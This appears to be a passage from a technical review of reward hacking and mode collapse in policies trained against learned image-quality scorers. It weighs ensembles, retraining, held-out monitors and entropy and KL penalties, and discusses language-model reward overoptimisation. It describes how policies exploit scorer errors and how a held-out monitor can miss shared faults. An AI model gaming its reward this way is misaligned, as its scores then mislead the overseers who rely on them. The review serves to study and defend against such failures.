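If the pairs are independent, guessing would give about 101 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. DeQA and HPS are indistinguishable from guessing. MANIQA is three standard deviations below the guessing score, so optimising it might favour such faults. The test covers only one kind of fault, so it is weak evidence of how well these metrics detect blur or compression.

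On the WISE benchmark, which rates generated pictures for consistency with the request, realism and aesthetics, every trained generator scored higher than the untrained one on all three. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452 with HPS as the reward and to 0.410 with GDino. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the policy worse than before, so these scores don't show hacking by their definition, even though the pictures had faults that a better reward could have prevented. Testing the HPS generator after its collapse might have given a different result.

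### What carries over to a camera

A policy that only chooses views of a real room can't produce impossible anatomy, such as an extra arm, so a scorer's failure to detect it does no harm. In a rendered room, that failure could matter, because the policy can choose camera positions from which the rendering is faulty.

The scorers' biases are more likely to carry over to viewing policies. If a scorer rates vivid colour highly, a generator can raise the saturation, but a camera has to find something colourful, such as the blue display that attracted the agents in *GAIT*. If a scorer rates simple scenes built around one object highly, a cropping policy would cut away the surroundings. These biases produce ordinary-looking pictures, so they would be harder to notice than a bent racket.

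Policies that can also process the picture have another way to exploit a scorer, as the video metric VMAF illustrates. Netflix developed VMAF to predict viewers' ratings by comparing a processed video with its original. Sharpening the video or increasing its contrast can raise the score even while making the video less faithful to the original. Netflix therefore introduced a variant, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), that discounts these gains. This variant is useful for comparing compression methods fairly, but it also discounts sharpening that viewers may like. A camera that controls its exposure could exploit a scorer in a similar way, while one without that control could only move to where the light is already harsher.

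### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different errors, a view that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. An engineer can reward the policy with the mean of several scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, such as the variance. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three scorers.

| View | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
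|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Mirror | 2 | 9, 9, 7 | 8.3 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Ceiling beams | 9 | 10, 9, 7 | 8.7 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Poster | 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mean ranks the mirror above the window, and both cautious rules correct this. However, the cautious rules also rank the window above the ceiling beams, an unusual view that people would prefer. None of the rules corrects for the poster, because all three scorers overrate it equally.

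An ensemble therefore helps less the more its members share errors. In the earlier model with 32 views and normal errors, replacing one scorer with the mean of four raises the expected true quality from 1.46 to 1.85 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.52 if each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.8. Taking the lowest score works best against rare, large errors. In the earlier example with 128 candidates and one view in 50 badly overrated, adding a second scorer with independent errors cuts the chance that some candidate is badly overrated by every scorer from 92% to 5%. If both scorers always overrate the same views, the chance stays at 92%.

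Scorers trained on the same photographs probably share many errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combined language-model scorers from successive rounds of training and found that averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the latest scorer alone. Averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both worked substantially better when the scorers had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

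Hong and colleagues combined scorers with different purposes. Training on HPS and GDino together gave a realism score of 0.481 on WISE, slightly better than either alone. T2I-R1, a separate system that combines four scorers, reached 0.495. Neither combination included a scorer that reliably detected structural faults. Adding one raised the scores to 0.577 and 0.558 respectively, so it helped more than adding further scorers that missed those faults.

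### Retraining on what the policy produces

Another way to repair a scorer is to retrain it on human ratings of the views the policy now chooses. In the toy room, people would rate the pictures of the mirror, the retrained scorer would give the mirror about 2, and the policy would move on to the window or the fireplace. In a larger scene, the policy might instead move on to another overrated view, and the engineer would have to repeat the process.

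Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that k rounds of retraining, each covering an equal share of the distance d, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and adding the same amount again would take four rounds in total. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a gold scorer in place of people. In each round they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new scorer and optimised a policy against it. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small gap remained between the trained scorer's score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues predicted roughly this pattern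 of diminishing returns, but the experiment doesn't directly test their formula, because the best version restarted from the original policy in every round, so its distance from that policy didn't accumulate across rounds.

That restart mattered. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, its choices had become too uniform for further training to improve them much, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds also worked better than using only the newest. Both precautions seem sensible for a camera that has collapsed onto one view, because new ratings would cover only that view, and a scorer trained on them alone could lose what it had learned about the rest of the room.

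A small set of labelled failures can also help. For their additional scorer, ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues used about 200 generated pictures, some with faults and some without. They did not retrain a network. Instead, an automatic procedure refined the instruction given to an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

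ArtifactReward got 80% of the 202 pairs right but ranked the faulty picture higher in 39. A generator trained against it for long enough might learn to produce the kinds of faults in those 39 pairs. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576, but aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

An engineer could reduce the number of labels needed by treating everything the current policy chooses as a bad example and ordinary photographs as good ones. This would lower the mirror's score, but it would also lower the window's score whenever the policy chose it, and the policy could then raise its score by leaving good views. No form of retraining helps when the raters lack the evidence they need. For example, people who are shown seven clean viewports of a damaged panorama will keep rating them as clean.

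### Training the scorer on damaged or altered pictures

Some corrections need no human labels. An engineer can deliberately damage pictures and train the scorer to rank the clean versions higher. AutoPhoto does this with exposure, and RL-ScanIQA owes much of its accuracy on unfamiliar collections to this method. But the scorer learns to rank only the kinds of damage the engineer included. When the pictures are undamaged, a camera earns its reward through its choice of subject and angle, and there is no automatic rule for ranking those choices. CropReward's anchored score has a similar limit, because it fixes what zero means without correcting the scorer's preferences among crops.

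A scorer can also react too strongly to changes that people would hardly notice. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this in image generators by perturbing both the picture and the scorer's weights during training. The generator then follows gradients from this more robust scorer, so it gains less from a high score that a slight change would destroy. According to the paper, perturbing both works better than perturbing either alone.

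Most viewing policies don't follow the scorer's gradients through the pixels, so they can't make the fine adjustments that a generator can. They can still make small moves to exploit a scorer that fluctuates between nearly identical views, as the one behind *GAIT* does. A camera that returns to the same room thousands of times could learn which positions happen to score well. An engineer could smooth out isolated peaks by averaging the score over several small shifts of the camera. If errors at nine neighbouring positions were independent, averaging would cut their standard deviation to a third. Averaging would do little about the mirror, because the scorer overrates it from every nearby position.

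### Keeping a scorer out of training

A scorer that is not used in training can help detect reward hacking. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the engineer can stop training or return to an earlier version of the policy. Hong and colleagues found this pattern with PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, none of which rose consistently during training, regardless of the training reward. Stopping or going back limits how far the policy can exploit the training scorer, but does not repair the scorer itself.

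The alarm fails if the held-out scorer misses the same faults as the training scorer. HPS and DeQA, for example, both do no better than guessing on structural faults. If a generator were trained on HPS and monitored with DeQA, agreement between the two would be little evidence that the pictures were sound.

A scorer also becomes less independent the more often it is used. Raychev and colleagues usually rated 47 stages of each policy's training. If all 47 were equally good and their ratings had independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 Elo points, the highest rating would exceed the true one by about 67 points on average, purely because it was the maximum. Raychev and colleagues also compared the mean of each policy's five best ratings, which is less sensitive to one lucky stage, and found the same pattern in seven of eight settings. An engineer who uses one scorer to choose the stopping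 point should use another to report the result.

In a follow-up, Raychev and colleagues took the best-rated stories from two pairs of policies and had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare them. It preferred the stories from the policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). They call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which policies were better. But the gold judge's gaps in these two settings, 135 and 269 Elo points, imply about 60 wins in 80 for the verdict-only policies, far above the top of the interval. Much of their advantage therefore seems to depend on the judge, although the new judge used a different rubric and Elo gaps don't convert exactly into wins in a new set of comparisons.

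The new judge was a model from the same family as all the others, so it can't show which stories people would prefer. Human comparisons at a few stages of training would be a better check and need not be very expensive. If people prefer the later stage 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Sheng and colleagues collected 3,000 comparisons to test CropAlign after its training had finished.

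## Why does a policy settle on one view, and do entropy and reference penalties prevent it?

A better scorer would keep the camera in the toy room away from the mirror but would not stop it from settling on the window alone. Engineers usually try to prevent this with an entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, or a reference penalty, which discourages moving away from a starting policy. They also use the reference penalty against reward hacking. For a simple choice among views, we can calculate exactly which policy each method favours.

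### One view is enough to maximise a score

Suppose a policy chooses view v with probability π(v), and the scorer gives that view a score of R(v). The expected reward is the weighted average

J(π) = Σ π(v) R(v)

Moving 1% of the probability from a view that scores 0.70 to one that scores 0.80 adds 0.001 to the expected reward J, however often the policy already chooses the better view. Because there are no diminishing returns, the policy with the highest expected reward always chooses the top-scored view, even if its lead is tiny. If several views tie for the top score, every mixture of them, including always choosing one, has the same expected reward. The same reasoning applies to whole paths in a tour, unless the reward depends on a set of views or paths taken together, as some diversity rewards do.

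### Training can pick a winner between equal views

Take the toy room without the mirror, so that the window and the fireplace score 8 and the bare wall scores 3. Policy networks usually give each view a number z and make its probability proportional to e^z. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when such a policy follows the exact gradient of J:

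rate of change of log(πᵢ / πⱼ) = πᵢ(Rᵢ − J) − πⱼ(Rⱼ − J)

The window and the fireplace beat the average by the same amount, but the equation multiplies that lead by the view's current probability, so the more probable of the two pulls further ahead. If training starts with the window at 40% and the fireplace and wall at 30% each, the window has 71% and the fireplace 28% when the wall has fallen to 1%. When the wall reaches 0.1%, they have 85% and 15%, and in the limit the fireplace's probability goes to zero.

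Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential, but in this example it slows down because the updates shrink as the wall disappears and J approaches 8. If every view had the same score, the exact gradient would be zero and the policy would not change.

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so the policy can drift toward one view even when no view is worse. Suppose two views have equal scores and equal probabilities, and the baseline b in the REINFORCE rule is too low, so every choice looks better than expected. Each update then makes the view just chosen more likely. If the learning rate multiplied by the reward's lead over the baseline is 0.5, which is large enough to show the effect quickly, the first three choices are all the same in 44% of runs, compared with 25% if the probabilities stayed equal. In those runs, the chosen view then has a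 probability of 76%. Neither view has an advantage on average, but the updates get smaller near the extremes, so the policy tends to stay there. An exact baseline would remove this drift.

GRPO, the method that trained CropAlign, avoids the problem for exact ties because it compares rewards within a group. But its usual form also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 then produce the same updates as 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, so the policy learns as strongly from noise as from a real difference. He et al. left out this division when they trained an image generator to write legible text. Their diversity measure fell from 21.8 before training to 19.4 without the division, compared with 18.2 with it.

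Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the ideal policy choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up in one region despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version reached all four. In the full toy room, the corrected ideal policy would choose the window and fireplace 29% of the time each, the mirror 32% and the wall 11%. These shares depend on where the scorer puts zero, since adding 100 to every score would make them nearly equal. The method also needs non-negative rewards, and it estimates each probability by counting repeats within a group. Full scanpaths would rarely repeat, and without repeats every path would get the same estimate and the correction would do nothing.

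### What does an entropy bonus restore?

With an entropy bonus of weight β, the policy maximises

Σ π(v) R(v) + β H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one view to another can't improve the total. This means that R(v) − β log π(v) must be the same for every view, which gives

π(v) ∝ exp(R(v) / β)

The odds between two views are therefore exp((R₁ − R₂) / β). For scores of 0.80 and 0.70, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. The probability of choosing the best view also depends on how many views there are. If one view scores 0.80 and 31 others score 0.70, the policy chooses the best one 8% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01.

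A suitable β also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score squares the odds between two views, although it leaves SRCC and PLCC unchanged. If the policy receives a score at every step, small differences add up over a path. Two fifteen-step tours whose scores differ by 0.1 per step differ by 1.5 in total, so at β = 0.1 the odds between them are about 3 million to 1 if the bonus covers the entropy of the whole path.

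Equal scores give equal probabilities at any positive β, so an entropy bonus can undo accidental drift between the window and the fireplace. It doesn't correct the scorer's mistake about the mirror:

| β | Window and fireplace, each | Wall | Mirror | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 10.2% | 34.0% | 5.4 |
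| No use of scores | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.25 |

No β raises the mean quality above 5.45, although a policy that split its time between the window and the fireplace would reach 8. A large bonus limits the damage mainly by reducing the scorer's influence on the policy, even where its scores are accurate.

### What does a reference penalty restore?

A reference penalty replaces β H(π) with −β KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the reference policy. The optimum becomes

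π(v) ∝ π₀(v) exp(R(v) / β)

If the reference chooses all views equally often, the penalty is the same as an entropy bonus. Otherwise, the best policy's odds between two views are the reference odds multiplied by the odds that come from the scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that views with equal scores therefore keep their reference odds, whatever the value of β. If the reference chooses the window 9 times as often as the fireplace and both score 8, so does the best policy. The penalty can restore variety lost in training only if the reference had it.

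Unlike an entropy bonus, a good reference can help against the mirror. Suppose that it gives the window and the fireplace 45% each, the wall 9% and the mirror 1%. At β = 1, the mirror gets only 3% of the choices and mean quality is 7.8. At β = 0.2, the mirror gets 62% and mean quality falls to 4.3. The mirror overtakes the window at

β = (difference in score) / (difference in log reference probability) = 1 / log 45 ≈ 0.26

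In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the same formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch at about β = 0.13, and it did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The penalty does much less to stop a policy from leaving something out. In the earlier panorama, 24 clean viewports score 8 and 8 damaged ones score 2, and the predicted quality is the mean of the seven viewports chosen. If the reference picks viewports at random and may repeat them, the penalty for avoiding the damage entirely is only log(32/24), or 0.29, per choice before multiplying by β, because the policy still chooses only viewports that the reference chooses often. At β = 1, the best policy misses the damage in all seven choices 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the reference. At β = 0.1, it misses the damage almost every time.

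### Human scanpaths as the reference

Fan and colleagues trained their path generator to imitate people before they trained it to predict ratings. A designer could go further and penalise the policy for departing from human viewing habits. According to the formula, this should help somewhat when the policy is trained to maximise its score, because people seldom stare at views like a ceiling corner, where the scorer is least reliable.

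But the policy would also be biased against views that people overlook. If people face the horizon nine times as often as the sky and both views score the same, the policy will also choose the horizon nine times as often. At β = 0.1, the sky would have to score 0.22 higher for the policy to choose both equally often. If the reference gives zero probability to a view that nobody in the recordings chose, the penalty for choosing it is infinite, even if that view contains the only damage in the panorama.

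A small set of recordings can also make the reference too confident. Suppose the reference predicts the next viewing direction with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 20 degrees. If the policy has the same spread but aims 40 degrees away, the KL is 2. If both standard deviations are 5 degrees, the KL is 32. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a related problem in a control task by shrinking the reference's variance towards zero while keeping its average action fixed, at a level good enough for 60% of the best performance. The penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns collapsed or fell. A reference fitted to human scanpaths would therefore need a generous spread, including some probability for directions that nobody in the recordings chose.

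### Does randomness help in practice?

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an entropy bonus helps only by making exploration less dependent on luck. The agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a good reward in another corner and a better one in a third. The gradient was calculated exactly to remove sampling noise, but about 25% of random starting policies still ended at the worse reward. None did when an entropy bonus was added and then reduced during training.

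Ahmed and colleagues explain this by the shape of the objective. None of the small changes they tried around the worse solution raised the reward, and a valley of poor policies separated it from the better solution. With the entropy bonus, many small changes raised the objective, and making the policies more random opened a smoother path between the two solutions. In simulated walking tasks, they found that more random policies also learned faster, but they stress that the effect depends on the environment.

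This supports using an entropy bonus early in training to stop a policy from settling too soon. But once the bonus has decayed to zero, the best policy is again the one with the highest score. The reward in the grid was correct, so finding its maximum was useful. With the toy room's scorer, an early entropy bonus would make the camera more likely to find the mirror.

*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on an entropy bonus for a viewing policy. Its system, SUGARL, plays 26 Atari games while seeing only part of the screen. One policy plays the game and another chooses which of 16 overlapping regions to look at. Both receive the game reward plus a penalty that grows when a separate network infers the player's last action from the views less accurately. The reward therefore favours views that show what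 the player is doing, and it includes no picture-quality score.

One version of SUGARL used soft actor-critic, a training method with a built-in entropy bonus. With a view of 30 × 30 pixels out of 84 × 84, it scored 0.358 when automatic tuning adjusted the bonus to hold entropy near a target, and 0.730 when the bonus's weight for the viewing policy was fixed at 0.2. A standard agent that sees the whole screen scores 1. SUGARL without the penalty based on inferring actions scored 0.307, so automatic tuning removed most of that penalty's benefit.

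Shang and Ryoo suggest that high entropy may be a poor goal for a viewing policy, because useful views are often concentrated. In the tank game Battlezone, their learned policy mostly watched the fixed gunsight and the area where enemies appear. In Boxing, it moved around to follow the action. Following a boxer across the screen varies the view over time without any random choices, whereas an entropy bonus makes each choice more random. The result doesn't show that every entropy bonus is harmful, since the better setting still included one. It also doesn't separate the effect of a fixed weight from that of a smaller one.

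### A penalty only where the scorer is doubtful

A reference penalty holds the policy back on every view, including those that the scorer judges well. GARDO, the image-generation method that He and colleagues introduced in December 2025, applies it to only about 10% of each batch. To find these samples, it calculates

doubt = win rate under the training scorer − mean win rate under two other scorers

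where the win rate is the share of the other samples in the batch that a sample beats. If the mirror beat every other view on the training scorer but only 50% and 30% of them on the other two, its doubt would be 0.6. The policy would pay the penalty for choosing it but could still move freely towards the window.

GARDO also resets the reference to the current policy when the KL passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps if it does not. This lets the policy keep improving, but it weakens the protection. If training reached the optimum before every reset, the policy after k rounds would be

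π(v) ∝ π₀(v) exp(k R(v) / β)

Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would then allow as much concentration as one round at β = 0.01. GARDO's resets can come sooner than that, so this comparison is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

GARDO multiplies each above-average sample's lead over the group mean by that sample's distance from its nearest neighbour in a space of image features. It doesn't apply this scaling to below-average samples, so a bad picture can't gain merely by being unusual.

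He et al. tested GARDO on GenEval, which checks whether generated pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore are preference scorers not used in training.

| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No reference penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every sample, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
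| GARDO without its diversity factor, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO achieves nearly all of the training-score gain of unpenalised training and loses much less on the held-out scorers. The ordinary penalty does better than GARDO on both held-out scorers and keeps diversity almost unchanged, but its GenEval score is lower. Which is preferable depends on how much one trusts GenEval. GARDO uses Aesthetic and ImageReward, two of the measures that He and colleagues call unseen, to decide which samples to penalise, so they are weaker evidence than HPSv3 and PickScore.

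The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of penalizing only doubtful samples. A weight of 0.04 on 10% of samples averages 0.004 across the batch, less than half the ordinary penalty's 0.01. A uniform penalty of 0.004 might have achieved some of the same gain, but the table doesn't include one.

A separate counting test shows that a strong reference penalty can limit what a generator learns. The generator trained on requests for one to nine objects and then had to draw ten, which it almost never managed before training. It succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty, 9% with a penalty of 0.04 on every sample, and 38% with GARDO. A penalty might limit a camera in the same way if its reference rarely visits the best view of a room.

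GARDO's uncertainty test could work on camera views with little change, since it needs only a batch of views and two extra scorers. It would catch the mirror if the other scorers rated it lower, but it would miss the poster, because all the scorers overrate it. It would also miss the policy that avoids a damaged sky, because each viewport that policy chooses is clean.

### Is the objective designed to collapse?

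GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity often disappears because training succeeds. With a reference penalty weight of 0.001, which they call common, a score difference of 0.1 gives odds of e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) to 1, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited data would produce a policy that almost always makes the same choice. They add that an entropy bonus has the same problem, and that a reference penalty preserves any imbalance the reference policy has between equally good answers.

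*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula: the best policy avoids mode collapse because it gives every action some probability if the reference does. That is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. But at odds of 22,000 to 1, a camera making one choice a second would show the less likely view about once every six hours.

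A more useful reply is to choose β according to the score differences that matter. If people can't tell apart views whose scores differ by 0.1, a designer who wants odds of at most 2 to 1 between them needs β to be at least 0.1 / log 2, or about 0.14. A larger β also gives clearly worse views a larger share of the probability.

Reversing the KL, so that the penalty is KL(π₀ ‖ π), changes the optimum to

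π(v) = β π₀(v) / (Λ − R(v))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction less important than the weight and the scale of the scores. For scores of 0.80 and 0.70, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.01, however, it reduces the odds from 22,000 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The reversed penalty grows without limit as the policy abandons a view that the reference uses, so it should also help against leaving things out. Equal scores still keep their reference odds.

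Their own remedy changes the reward. For every view that scores above a chosen threshold, it uses

R(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(v))

where z is the view that the reference chooses most often among those above the threshold. If the reference odds are 9 to 1 and β = 0.1, the less common view gets an extra 0.22, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. They report that this improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

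In the toy room, with a threshold of 8, the policy would choose the window, the fireplace and the mirror about a third of the time each. Mean quality would be 6, compared with 2 for a camera that always shows the mirror. The method removes the mirror's extra point but still treats the mirror as a good view, so it addresses mode collapse more fully than reward hacking.

### Rare but enormous errors

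*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when scoring errors have heavy tails. If a policy shows a view with a score above t once in every t choices, the mean score rises by at least 1. The table gives the approximate KL divergence from the reference that this requires for two distributions of scores under the reference, a standard normal and one in which the chance of a score above t is 1/t³.

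| t | KL, normal tail | KL, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.013 |

If the predictor's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the trained policy can raise its mean score by the same amount with less and less KL divergence by choosing views with more extreme scores but choosing them less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can reach any mean score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. If the extreme scores come from predictor errors, its true quality may be no better than the reference's.

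They also prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and quality and error are independent with light tails, reducing β makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit. The result depends on independence. They give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors only on mediocre cases. The highest scores then come from mediocre cases, and optimisation brings no benefit even though the tails are light.

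Tests of two language-model scorers suggest that their score distributions mostly have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each scorer, and 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with one of them. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the mean score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of about 13.

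An engineer can check whether picture scorers behave the same way by scoring many random views of a room and looking at the tail of the distribution. In one *GAIT* room, the highest score was nearly five standard deviations above the mean, which a normal distribution would produce about once in two million views. That is some evidence of a heavier tail, but the room may just have had one exceptionally good view.

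A simpler precaution is to limit the score of each view. CropAlign's reward can't exceed 1.05, so an enormous score can't make up for a crop being rare. A policy that picks from 32 viewports with equal reference probabilities has no extremely rare options. But these limits rule out only the extreme case. The mirror scores only 9, and the policy still chooses it most of the time when β is small.

### Penalising places instead of moves

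Most reference penalties compare the actions that two policies take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can be ineffective. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, Laidlaw's group proposes comparing how much time the policies spend in each state instead.

This might matter when a camera can stay at one view. Suppose the reference never starts at the mirror. On each step, it moves to the mirror with probability 1% and otherwise stays where it is. Once at the mirror, it stays there with probability 99% on each step. A policy that goes to the mirror on its first step and stays for the other fourteen has a KL of log 100, or 4.6, on the first step and only 0.01 on each later one, an average of 0.32 per step. Over the same fifteen steps, the reference would be at the mirror about 7% of the time and this policy all of the time, so the KL between their shares of time at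 each view is about 2.6. Raising β could make the action penalty equally large, but it would also increase the penalty for moving to any other rarely chosen view.

A KL penalty on the time spent at each view is harder to calculate than one on actions. The training program already computes the probability of each action the policy takes, but it has to estimate how often each policy reaches each view. Counting visits would be practical with 32 viewports, but less so for a camera that can stand anywhere in a room. Kwa and colleagues add that their result about heavy tails also applies to this kind of penalty. The penalty would also do little to stop a policy from avoiding the damaged part of a panorama. Against a reference that looks everywhere equally, a policy can skip a quarter of the viewports with a KL of only 0.29.

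## Which diversity rewards have been used, and can they be exploited too?

An entropy bonus rewards random choices, regardless of what the views show. A diversity reward compares the policy's choices with one another, or with earlier ones, and is higher when they differ. The kind of collapse it can discourage depends on what it compares.

### Four kinds of comparison

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Video Summarization with Diversity-Representativeness Reward* (Zhou, Qiao and Xiang, 2018) compares the frames within one video summary. RL-ScanIQA's coverage reward compares several paths over one panorama, and *GAIT* uses exclusion poses to compare the present episode with earlier ones. DRIFT, from *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the pictures that an image generator makes for the same request.

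| Comparison | Diversity reward | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Views within one path | Mean dissimilarity over all pairs | Video summaries (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Paths within a set | Share of viewports visited − mean overlap | 360-degree image quality (RL-ScanIQA) |
| This episode with earlier ones | Distance to the nearest stored pose, relative to its radius and capped at 1 | Camera tours (*GAIT*) |
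| Outputs in a feature space | Mean squared distance from the other outputs | Image generation (DRIFT) |

Rewarding varied views within one path does not prevent complete mode collapse, because a policy that follows the same varied path on every run earns the full reward. Rewarding differences between several paths over the same image discourages this, but the policy can still use the same set of paths for every image. A designer could reward paths for differing between images, but a policy could earn that reward by assigning each image a different arbitrary path.

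Some rewards meant to encourage variety don't compare outputs with each other. In *PAST*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward an image generator at each step for the squared distance between its current picture and the random noise it started from. They reduce this bonus and strengthen a reference penalty as the picture becomes cleaner. They say the bonus encourages diverse generation, but its formula allows every run to end at much the same picture. Similarly, a camera rewarded for distance from its starting pose could earn the reward by going to the same far corner every time.

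### Varied frames in a video summary

Zhou and colleagues train a network to shorten videos without human labels. The network takes two frames per second of video and gives each a probability of being kept. Training draws a selection using these probabilities, calculates one reward for the whole selection and updates the network by REINFORCE. The reward is the sum of two parts:

R_div = mean of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of selected frames

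R_rep = exp(−mean distance from each frame in the video to the nearest selected frame)

Both parts of the reward use features from an image-recognition network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The representativeness reward, R_rep, is high when every part of the video resembles some selected frame. Selecting another frame can never lower R_rep, so the network that selects frames could raise it by keeping them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise that network when its average probability of keeping a frame departs from 0.5.

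R_rep, like R_div, can reward selecting an odd frame. Suppose a ten-second video has 20 frames, 19 of which have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to one another. The other frame shows a finger over the lens and has a similarity of 0 to the rest. With features scaled to length 1, selecting five ordinary frames gives an R_div of 0.10 and an R_rep of 0.68. Replacing one of them with the finger frame raises R_div to 0.46 because it is unlike the others, and raises R_rep to 0.72 because no other frame represents it well.

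Zhou and colleagues also count any two frames more than 20 samples (ten seconds) apart as completely dissimilar, because similar scenes at different times may both matter to the story. This rule applied to about 50–70% of pairs early in training and 80–90% later, a rise they attribute to the higher reward for choosing distant frames. For most pairs, the diversity reward therefore did not depend on what the frames showed. A program that kept one frame every eleven seconds would earn the maximum R_div on any video without analyzing any images. Even if frames were picked at random from a two-minute video, 84% of pairs would be more than ten seconds apart.

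### Random summaries scored as well

Zhou and colleagues tested their rewards on two collections, SumMe (25 videos) and TVSum (50 videos). They used the F1 score, which measures how much a summary's frames overlap with those in human summaries. The last row of the table comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries* (Otani, Nakashima and colleagues, 2019), which replaced the network's scores with random numbers.

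| Source of the frame scores | F1 on SumMe (%) | F1 on TVSum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity reward without the ten-second rule | 39.3 | 55.7 |
| Diversity reward | 40.5 | 56.2 |
| Representativeness reward | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| Both rewards | 41.4 | 57.6 |
| Random numbers | 41 | 57 |

In the ablation, each part of the reward seems to help, but random scores do about as well as the full method. On TVSum, random summaries even beat human ones, which scored 54% when Otani and colleagues compared each person's summary with everyone else's.

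The steps that turn frame scores into a summary explain this. A program cuts the video into segments, averages the scores in each, and picks the set of segments with the highest total that fits within 15% of the video's length. Long segments use up too much of that allowance, so the program mostly picks short ones, whatever their scores. Otani and colleagues tested random cuts that produced roughly equal numbers of segments of about 30 and 90 frames, so the short segments filled about a quarter of the video. If two unrelated summaries each take 15% of the video from that quarter, they will share about 60% of their frames by chance. On TVSum, random scores with this segmentation had a measured F1 of 58%.

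Otani and colleagues also had 30 people judge each pair of summaries of the SumMe videos. The judges slightly preferred the random summaries to those from Zhou and colleagues' network, and 46% of the answers rated the two equally. But the comparison wasn't very sensitive, since the judges favoured human summaries over random ones by only 0.17 on a scale that ran to 2.

Comparing the frame scores directly avoids the segment problem. On TVSum, the network's scores had an SRCC of 0.026 with human scores, compared with 0 for random numbers and 0.204 for one person's scores against the others'. The network therefore seems to have learned very little from the reward about what people find important.

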